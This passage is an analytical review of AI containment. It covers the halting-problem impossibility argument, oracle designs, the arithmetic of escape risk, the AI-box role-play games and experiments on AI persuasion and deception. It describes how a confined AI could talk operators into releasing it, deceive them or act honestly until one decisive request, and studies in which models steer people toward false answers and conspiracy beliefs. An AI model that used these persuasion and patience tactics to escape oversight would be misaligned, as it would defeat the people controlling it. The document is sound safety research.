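*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. Its proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of finding a single method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such method exists. If one did, someone could write a program that uses the method to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The method would be wrong about that program, so it can't be right about all programs.

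Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two tasks. A function called Harm takes a program *R* and its input *D*, and determines whether running *R* on *D* will harm people. A function called Control then blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. The proof shows that nobody can write Harm:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and gives the right answer for every program and input.
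2. Take any program *T* with any input *I*. While it runs it is isolated from the world, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and, if that ever finishes, carries out a command that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops, and never gets as far as the harmful command if *T* runs forever.
5. So applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether *T* stops.
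6. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

For example, suppose *T* checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The HaltHarm built from this *T* is dangerous if the conjecture is false and harmless if it is true, so a perfect safety checker would have to settle the conjecture to classify this one short program.

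The proof so far concerns programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes at least one command that harms people.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof is correct, but it is about a very demanding kind of containment, one that must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The difficulty disappears if operators are willing to block some harmless programs. A one-line rule that blocks everything never lets a harmful program run. A more useful rule allows only programs that someone has proved harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice people would have to accept a small error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful, but the proof doesn't rule out a method whose only errors are blocking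 harmless programs.

An air gap works without any judgment about the program, because the machine has no network connection whatever the program computes. The proof assumes that HaltHarm can issue a command that harms people, but a box is meant to leave the AI with no such command. An AI in a sealed room can still send text to a reader. Whether some text would make that reader do harm is a question about people, and the halting problem has no bearing on it.

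*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes a different objection. Although no method can judge every program, people only need to judge the one in front of them. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have already verified that a whole operating system does what its specification requires.

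Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be restricted that way. CSER replies that an AI can be very capable without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people normally carry out only the ones that serve some purpose, and designers could build an AI to do the same.

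CSER has the stronger mathematical argument, but that doesn't mean anyone can verify a powerful AI in practice, and CSER concedes that complex programs may have consequences nobody intended. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as they can before stopping. When they wrote, mathematicians hadn't settled which five-state machine wrote the most, and nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of the machines. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. So people can decide particular hard cases, but this one took decades of work on machines far simpler than any AI.

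Because a real computer has finite memory, a large enough computer could in principle check everything it might do, but there are far too many possible states to do this in practice. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and they would like the number that needs checking to be closer to 2^80. They propose building AIs from parts already proved safe, joined in ways that preserve the proof, instead of training an AI first and trying to prove something about it afterwards.

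They also want a guarantee that the AI will stop. If it always stops, a filter can examine each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless stock answer. A language model meets this condition because developers limit the length of its replies. If they run the same model in a loop as an agent, it is guaranteed to stop only if they also limit the number of rounds.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is the filter, because someone has to write a rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. For a program that reports the probability that a picture shows a cat, the rule can require a number between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write the rule for a program that proposes cancer treatments.

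### Answers that gain the oracle nothing

Designers can try to remove an AI's motive for giving dangerous answers instead of filtering those answers out. The counterfactual oracle, for example, shuts down before anyone reads its answer. But if it always shuts down without a reward, it has no reason to give a good answer either. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) solve this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* with an occasional hidden test.

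Suppose people ask what a company's stock will be worth in three months. Usually the oracle answers, shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. But with some small probability, nobody sees the answer, an event Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then stores the answer, waits three months, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. If *o* is the answer and *F* the true value, the reward can be −(*F* − *o*)². The average reward is highest when *o* is the oracle's honest expectation of *F*.

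The oracle can earn a reward for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer. Writing to persuade a reader would lower that reward by making the answer less accurate, and the oracle earns nothing when someone does read it, so its best policy is to answer truthfully every time.

The answers describe a world in which nobody saw them. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased unread, the company's profit stayed at a value fixed in advance, but publishing a prediction changed the profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the erased predictions but not for the published ones.

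Medical questions are harder to handle this way. To ask the oracle whether a treatment works, people would have to test the treatment in the erased cases without having seen the oracle's answer, and let the automatic system record the result. If one answer in a hundred is erased and each test is a clinical trial, the oracle would learn very slowly from its rewards.

The low-bandwidth oracle can become dangerous when a project combines answers from its safe list. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a project that trusts any message of up to 5 bits but needs 10 bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. If two oracles supply 5 bits each, they could together send a message that neither could send alone. The project can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first oracle's half before running the second oracle. A single oracle that answers many questions poses the same problem if it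 cares about its later rewards, so each oracle must care only about its next answer.

Both designs are good evidence that an oracle can give useful answers without having a motive to manipulate. But the counterfactual design works only if the oracle pursues the reward its designers chose. Melo and colleagues describe the worry that a large model could behave as intended during training and pursue something else once deployed. A counterfactual oracle with an aim of its own, such as getting out, could write a persuasive message even if it lost the reward by doing so. The short list of answers is more reliable in this respect, because if every answer on it is safe, a single question is safe whatever the oracle's aim.

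### Does a small chance always add up to certainty?

In practice, none of these designs reduces the chance of escape to zero, if only because people build and run them. Hippke and Learned claim that every box will therefore fail, because a nonzero chance of escape in each period makes escape certain in time.

They are right if the chance of escape is the same in every conversation. At 0.1% per conversation, the chance of at least one escape is about 63% after 1,000 conversations and over 99.99% after 10,000.

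But suppose the chance of escape is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. It never reaches zero, yet the yearly chances add up to only 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …). The total risk can't be greater than that sum, and comes to just under 2% even if the box has to last forever.

The general condition is simple. Let *p*ₖ be the chance of escape in period *k* if the box has held until then. The chance that it survives *n* periods is

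(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

This shrinks to zero if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … grows without limit. If the chances shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite, and no single period makes escape certain, the chance that the AI never escapes stays above zero. The periods don't have to be independent, because each *p*ₖ is already conditional on the past.

| Yearly chance of escape | Total after 10 years | Total after 100 years | Total if the box must last forever |
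|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every year | just under 2% | just under 2% | just under 2% |

The middle row shows how little "certain in time" can mean. Its yearly chances of escape add up without limit, so escape is certain eventually, but the total would take around 10^30 years to reach 50%.

Uncertainty about whether a box is secure can also look like a constant risk of escape. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a box is completely secure, and that otherwise it has a flaw that gives the AI a 1% chance of escape in each conversation. Every conversation then carries some risk, but the total can never exceed 50%. If the box holds for 500 conversations, it is probably secure, and the risk in the next conversation is only about 1 in 15,000. This inference would not hold if the AI were waiting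 for a better moment, because its good behavior would then be much weaker evidence that the box is secure.

In a real laboratory, the yearly risk could rise or fall. Staff repair the weaknesses they find and get used to the AI's tricks, but they may also grow careless, and each new AI may be more capable than the last. Halving the risk every year is very demanding, since by the eleventh year it would have to be about 1 in 100,000. A much easier way to keep the sum of the yearly risks finite is to switch the AI off at some point, because the risk after that is zero. If a box has to hold for five years and the risk is 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 0.5%.

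However, one laboratory's success in confining its AI may not be enough. If 50 laboratories each had an independent risk of just under 2% that their AI would escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63%.

Hippke and Learned are therefore wrong that any nonzero chance is enough, but their argument shows how small the chance in each conversation has to be. If a project expects to hold 10,000 conversations and will accept a total risk of 1%, the chance of release in each must average no more than about one in a million. To show at the usual 95% confidence that its operators were that reliable, the project would need about three million test conversations without a release.

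## Role-play experiments: the AI-box games

It would take millions of test conversations to show that operators almost never give in. The closest thing to such tests is the AI-box game, and players have reported only a few dozen games.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list in July 2002 why he had invented the game. People kept telling him that they would build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them it was friendly. He replied that it could talk its way out whether it was friendly or not. They said they couldn't imagine anything that even a transhuman AI (one smarter than any person) could say to make them release it against their will, and he intended the game to show that they were wrong.

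Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself over a private chat channel. His opponent, the Gatekeeper, would play the operator and would collect $10 if he refused to release Yudkowsky during a conversation of at least two hours. Nathan Russell accepted in March 2002 and let him out. David McFadzean played in July for $20. He knew how the first game had ended and still thought nothing could persuade him, but he let Yudkowsky out too.

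Yudkowsky described three more games in his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He thought they were curious rather than convinced that a box could contain an AI. But the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He has never explained how he won, except to say that he used no bribe and no "super-clever special trick".

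### What the rules allow

The players in the first two games agreed on little beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards as a guide for later games, though he says he had already followed the ones that applied to the AI player.

The AI player may lie and manipulate but can't offer or threaten anything in the real world. The Gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up. Only the Gatekeeper can decide to release the AI, and they can refuse for any reason or none, even by dropping out of character. The Gatekeeper also settles disagreements about the rules. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both consent.

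Yudkowsky intended the game to test the strong claim that no possible message could persuade a determined person, not to be fair. The rules suit that purpose, but they are a poor model of a laboratory, where the operator can usually end the conversation and call somebody.

### The rule about cures

A human player can't produce a real cure for cancer, so without a special rule the Gatekeeper could win by demanding one. Yudkowsky's rules let the AI player answer "Okay, here's a cure for cancer", and both players treat the cure as real. If the Gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also reports the results of any test, so the Gatekeeper can't declare that the cure killed all the patients.

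The game removes most of what would protect a real operator. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, but in the game every cure passes if the AI player says so. Real trials would also give the project years to study the AI, whereas simulated ones take only as long as typing a sentence. And a real operator could consult an oncologist or a supervisor. The Gatekeeper may quote advice from imagined friends for the AI player to refute, but can't consult a committee, real or simulated.

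In one respect the rule favors the Gatekeeper, who gets the cure before deciding whether to release the AI. A reader commenting on *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a 2013 post by the pseudonymous player Tuxedage, pointed out that a Gatekeeper could promise freedom in return for the cure, take the cure and answer "ha ha just kidding". The rules allow this. A Gatekeeper who still releases the AI after receiving the cure must either feel bound by the promise or have decided that an AI that hands over cures is probably safe.

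The guard in Hippke and Learned's scenario has a dying daughter, but the cure in the game is imaginary and saves no one, so no player has a reason like that to say yes. The rule therefore makes the offer far more believable than it would be in a laboratory, but also far less tempting.

*About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a forum post, raised a different complaint, that the rule letting the AI player supply a cure just by saying so would also let it supply a text guaranteed to make the reader open the box. One reader suggested limiting the rule to things both players agree the AI could supply. The existing rules probably prevent this anyway, since the release has to be voluntary and the Gatekeeper settles disputes. The loophole also can't explain Yudkowsky's first two wins, because he hadn't yet written the rule.

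Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3* describes a later game in which the players reversed the rule. Tuxedage played the AI. The Gatekeeper, Alexei, feared the same loophole and asked to decide the facts of the imaginary world himself. If the AI player said that people were dying every day the box stayed shut, Alexei could reply that nobody died in this world. Alexei refused to release the AI. Tuxedage declined to blame the change for his loss, but Alexei thought he would have let the AI out under the original rules.

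If Alexei was right, part of an AI player's power comes from controlling the facts. A boxed AI wouldn't have that power. It could say that its drug had worked, but the hospital running the trial would know whether it had.

### The later games

Tuxedage's first reported win as the AI was against SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game as Gatekeeper. They used stricter rules, under which the Gatekeeper had to read and answer everything and couldn't look at other websites. A previous opponent read the log and confirmed that Tuxedage had kept to the rules. SoundLogic was later asked whhe stood by his decision to release the AI, and said that after a fair bit of thought he didn't. In a laboratory, his change of mind would have come too late unless the project had a waiting period before release.

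Tuxedage also played once as Gatekeeper, against someone who thought escape was easy. After 80 minutes, Tuxedage persuaded the AI player to stay in the box.

The second game Tuxedage reported losing in September 2013 lasted five hours. The anonymous Gatekeeper had prepared by studying Tuxedage's earlier posts. He nearly gave in and thought he might well have done so without that preparation. His account suggests that briefing operators about manipulation could help, though Tuxedage had published only general advice and no logs.

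Most conversations remain secret, but pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, published most of the log of a win. Part was lost when the Gatekeeper's computer restarted, and the players reconstructed that part from memory. The winning argument did not depend on a cure or any other gift.

The log also shows how loosely people play. pinkgothic had told the Gatekeeper, Tarwedge, that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18. Tarwedge was trying to run down the clock but forgot to check it, and he let the AI out about two minutes after the deadline, when he had already won. A neutral reviewer still counted the game as a win for the AI. She did have a reservation about the backstory, which said a competent team had built the AI, because this might have led Tarwedge to trust the AI.

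In early 2024 a software engineer called datawitch wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. A housemate, Ra, played the AI, and no money was at stake. datawitch had thought losing was impossible but, exhausted after about four hours, typed the words that released the AI.

| AI player and Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Nathan Russell, 2002 | $10 to the Gatekeeper for refusing | Release |
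| Yudkowsky and David McFadzean, 2002 | $20 to the Gatekeeper for refusing | Release |
| Yudkowsky and three others | Thousands of dollars from the Gatekeeper for a release | 1 release, 2 refusals |
| Tuxedage and Leotal, 2013 | Not reported | Refusal |
| Fjoelsvider and Tuxedage, 2013 | Not reported | Refusal (the AI player gave up) |
| Tuxedage and SoundLogic, 2013 | $40 from the Gatekeeper for a release | Release |
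| Tuxedage and two others, 2013 | Not reported | 2 releases |
| Tuxedage and Alexei, 2013 | $750 from the Gatekeeper for a release | Refusal |
| Tuxedage and an anonymous player, 2013 | $750 from the Gatekeeper for a release | Refusal |
| pinkgothic and Tarwedge, 2015 | None | Release, two minutes late |
| Ra and datawitch, 2024 | None | Release |

The table lists eight releases in 14 games, but the records behind it are poor. Tuxedage reported two of the wins in a single line added to an older post. The post about the two losses gives the total as four games in one place and six in another, perhaps because Tuxedage updated it later.

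The largest series is missing from the table because its score is uncertain. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. The wiki says only that he and Yudkowsky won many games but not all. One forum reader remembered a series, probably this one, in which all but one Gatekeeper gave in, but called the memory "extremely fallible". If the memory is right, people who hadn't volunteered were easier to persuade than the enthusiasts who sought out Yudkowsky and Tuxedage.

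### How much five games can show

Yudkowsky's five games are the best known, and he reported his losses as well as his wins. The Gatekeeper released the AI in three of the five, a rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The results therefore hardly show whether Gatekeepers usually refuse or nearly always give in.

Adding Tuxedage's six games as the AI brings the total to six releases in 11 games, with an interval for the release rate of about 23% to 83%. But that calculation assumes the AI had the same chance of release in every game, although the players, rules and stakes differed.

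The interval also doesn't account for how the players were selected, which was very different from how a laboratory would choose its operators. At first Yudkowsky wanted only opponents who favored boxing and said they couldn't imagine giving in. Such people may be unusually stubborn or unusually unprepared. Tuxedage chose the highest bidders, who presumably found the game fascinating.

Unpublished games could bias the evidence even more. One reader of datawitch's account had won as Gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. If only 10% of games ended in release, and players wrote up every release but only one refusal in ten, about 53% of the published games would be releases. Selective reporting can't explain the results of Yudkowsky or Tuxedage, assuming they disclosed all their games, but it is a serious problem for the isolated reports.

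### Does money make Gatekeepers firmer?

Yudkowsky won both of his small-stakes games but only one of his three large-stakes games. The difference could easily be luck. If stakes had no effect and he won three of the five games, both small-stakes games would be among his wins 30% of the time.

The rest of the table shows the same pattern. All five games with $40 or less at stake, or no money, ended in release, compared with one of the five in which a release would have cost the Gatekeeper hundreds or thousands of dollars. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about once in 42 tries. However, people are least likely to write up a Gatekeeper's refusal when little or no money was at stake.

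The one Gatekeeper who gave in when playing for large stakes later said he had entered the game intending to be indifferent to the money and wanting to see Yudkowsky's methods. So even that game may not have had high stakes for him.

Real stakes probably make people harder to persuade, and low-stakes games probably exaggerate how often a careful operator would give in. But a bet gives the Gatekeeper a real reason to refuse and none to accept, while an operator offered a cure would have both.

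### A human managed it, so a smarter AI should

People who take the games seriously argue that if a human with two hours and a chat window can sometimes win, a much more capable AI should win more often. datawitch lists the AI player's handicaps compared with a real AI, which would be smarter than Ra, might face a Gatekeeper in eight-hour shifts for years, and could also escape without the Gatekeeper's permission.

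The games were designed to test the belief that words alone could never move a committed person, and they are a good argument against it, because several players held that belief and were wrong. Before their games, SoundLogic put the AI player's chances at 1%, then at 10% after hearing about earlier games. Tarwedge said 0%, and datawitch thought losing was impossible. All three gave in. Alexei said 2% and held out, but decided afterwards that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable you are.

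The AI players' forecasts were no better. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance against Alexei (before the rule change) and 85% against the anonymous Gatekeeper, and lost both. If those estimates had been right, he would have had a 1.5% chance of losing both. pinkgothic expected to lose but won. So the confidence of either the AI player or the Gatekeeper is poor evidence about whether a box will hold.

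The argument is weaker as a forecast for real operators. It assumes that the AI is better at the same task, but a real operator's task differs from a Gatekeeper's. A Gatekeeper knows that typing a few words will release nothing. Several critics suspect that some Gatekeepers let the AI out because they enjoy the idea, or because a win for the AI draws attention to a danger they already believe in. An AI can't use either motive on an operator who knows that the release would be real.

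In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that a user called Byzantine Laser started on a forum for the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, another user pointed out that many prisoners presumably argue for their release and very few get out that way. He thought this was because a prison is a system with checks and penalties for disloyal guards, while the AI-box game isolates one person. Prisoners aren't superintelligent, so the comparison doesn't show that a prison could hold an AI. But the AI players weren't superintelligent either, and they seem to have won far more often than prisoners do, which suggests that the setup of the game accounts for much of their success.

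### The cost of secrecy

Yudkowsky kept his conversations secret so that nobody could read them and say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He argued that people will find it harder to believe it couldn't happen to them if they don't know what happened to the Gatekeeper.

This is a reasonable way to unsettle somebody who is too confident, but a bad way to collect evidence. Without a log, outsiders can't tell whether the Gatekeeper was really persuaded, got bored or wanted to help the cause. A scientist in the *Eclipse Phase* thread asked why anyone should believe the games had happened at all. That suspicion probably goes too far, since the Gatekeepers announced their own defeats and Yudkowsky admitted his. Still, Yudkowsky is right to call the results anecdotal.

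pinkgothic's log shows what publication does. One reader responded just as Yudkowsky had predicted, saying that he would never do what the Gatekeeper did if he were worried about an unfriendly AI. But he also found the log very convincing evidence that somebody would. Another reader still couldn't believe the result but accepted, as he hadn't with the secret games, that it was genuine. At least for these two, publishing made the case stronger.

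A better defense of secrecy is that an audience could change how people play. datawitch said many things to Ra that would be embarrassing in public, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. A Gatekeeper who expects an audience also has an extra reason to refuse. As a compromise, one reader proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions, such as whether the AI player offered a bribe or whether the Gatekeeper gave in to publicize AI safety. Tuxedage had already used outside readers to confirm that games had followed the rules.

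### What a proper test would take

A better version of the game would use recruited players, and its organizers would announce every game in advance and report every result. Hal Finney, an early reader of Yudkowsky's rules, suggested questioning each Gatekeeper in public beforehand so everyone could see how firm they were. To test whether promising a cure helps persuade Gatekeepers, the organizers would also need to choose at random which AI players may offer one.

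Testing whether the offer of a cure makes release more likely would take many games. Suppose that 10% of Gatekeepers release an AI that only asks, and 20% release one that offers a cure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organizers would need about 200 games of each kind. At two hours a game, that is about 800 hours of conversation.

Many people volunteer to be Gatekeepers, but few want to play the AI. Tuxedage felt terrible for days after losing to Alexei, disliked thinking up ways to manipulate people, and eventually set a price of $3,000 a game plus $3,000 more for a win, hoping nobody would pay it. A language model could play the AI in all 400 games.

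## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers have had language models try to persuade tens of thousands of people, usually to do something more ordinary than release a confined AI, such as change an opinion, choose a quiz answer or give away part of a small bonus.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test of AI against skilled human persuaders, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and they fixed their main analyses in advance. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The partner was either an AI or a person, and participants weren't told which. A comparison group chatted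 with an AI about something other than politics.

Every group of human persuaders except the randomly chosen members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were 87 of the best performers among 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also picked the positions that everyone argued for and did about eight hours of paid research on them.

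| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. Even the highest estimate for any one person, a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's.

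During coaching, the debaters argued with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Changing sides is more like an operator's decision to release an AI than an average shift in opinion is. But someone only slightly opposed to a policy can change sides by moving a few points, and an operator with firm orders starts much further from agreement.

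Persuasiveness also varies between AI models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with a total sample of 19,145. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. A laboratory therefore can't assume that operators who resisted one model would resist another.

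### Speed and quantity

In the experiments on UK policy, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

The likely explanation is the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims accounted for less, 75%, so a false claim seems to have worked about as well as a true one. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation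 (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

A correlation across 13 averages can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The restriction changed the AI's speed, message length and number of claims at once. Even if the claims are the cause, a longer list might persuade because it is more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular reader, or just because it looks like a stronger case.

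The AI didn't need to be good at working out what people were thinking to persuade them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 model tried to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. The first target was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. The model did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. But with human targets, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, most clearly when it had information about the target.

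This matters in the case of the guard with the dying daughter, because o3 was poor at discovering what somebody wants. Later models may be better at it, and an AI that already had the guard's personal details wouldn't need the skill. Keeping staff records away from a confined AI is easy and seems worthwhile.

### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether persuasion changed what people did, which is relevant here because releasing an AI is an action. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, or about 7 pence per person. The AI increased them by 21.3% of the bonus, more than three times as much.

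Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. An operator deciding whether to plug in a cable has a yes-or-no choice, so that smaller figure is probably the better guide.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI raised the signing of real petitions, also a yes-or-no choice, by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlated with its effects on behavior, so an AI that shifts opinions by 13 points could have a much larger or much smaller effect on what people do.

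People can find an AI convincing without acting on its advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to charity if they won. Those who discussed it with an AI rated their adviser as far more convincing than those who discussed it with a person. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI was instructed to advise, and it mostly went along with what people already intended. The result is reassuring about conversation with an AI that has no goal of its own, but it provides little evidence about one trying hard to get a particular answer.

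The effect of AI persuasion also depends on the subject of the conversation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about policy, money and health. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India, and about a third of them read similarly one-sided information cards instead of talking to the AI. In the financial conversations, the AI made people more likely to stake bonus money on their investments. In the health conversations, a version instructed to manipulate got more people to switch their preference between two fictional supplements. But neither that version nor a milder one significantly changed how many people gave up bonus money to try a supplement.

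A supplement for sleep or digestion offers far less than a cure for cancer, and nobody in the study was desperate. Still, the study's result is a reason not to assume that an AI will persuade people most easily about health.

### False answers and false beliefs

An AI making a false offer has to persuade people of something untrue. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders could steer quiz takers toward an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money for steering them to the assigned one. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person. When the assigned answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a person.

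People would have given some of those wrong answers anyway, since those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. Claude's deception produced about 15 extra errors per hundred questions, nearly twice as many as human deception.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. It was not clearly better at debunking theories than at promoting them. GPT-4o with its safeguards in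 place did about as well in both directions.

Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief considerably, to 4.6 points, and left the AI about as good at debunking. The rise shrank partly because the AI sometimes began assembling true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that misled by what they left out. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when asked to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

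These safeguards work only if the AI follows them. A developer who boxes an AI because it may be misaligned can't count on it to obey an instruction to be truthful, although the instruction would help with an AI that is merely too eager to please.

For confinement, the spread of the results matters more than the average. When the AI without safeguards argued for a conspiracy theory, 7% of participants moved at least 40 points toward believing it. They had started near the middle of the scale, so many must have finished close to certainty. Trust in AI was one of the strongest predictors of how far people moved, in either direction. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, which is a mildly encouraging sign about operators who work with these systems every day.

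In the last experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. When arguing for the theory, three of the four models raised private belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people who would post in its favor rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. Laboratory operators might likewise hesitate more if they had to explain a release in writing to their colleagues, but the experiment didn't test this.

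### Does a bad record protect people?

People learned to discount the AI during the quiz. Its lead over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each later question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also found that after quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%.

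That large drop only brought Claude down to the level of the paid human persuaders, who stayed at about 60% whether or not people had caught them in the same way.

The quiz takers could also rely on what they already knew. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how much people learn from being told the right answer afterwards. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. With feedback after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong AI 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, so the AI's record of wrong answers no longer protected them from following it.

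Feedback also helped less when people were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, participants had little confidence about the last question. Even after seeing the AI get four out of four answers wrong, they let it talk them into its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. They knew by then that the AI was often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

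An operator who hears about a cure gets no prompt feedback on whether the claim is true, because a clinical trial takes years. The project could provide some by regularly asking the AI questions whose answers the project already knows and showing the operators the score. This would expose an AI that is careless or lies all the time.

Trusting an AI because of its record could backfire if the AI is patient. After giving four correct answers, the helpful AI in the first experiment persuaded participants on 95% of last questions. It succeeded in 96% of the 24 cases where it argued for a false answer. The samples are small and participants found the questions hard, but the worry is that a confined AI could likewise be honest until it makes the one request that matters.

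### Eight weeks of hints and one open conversation

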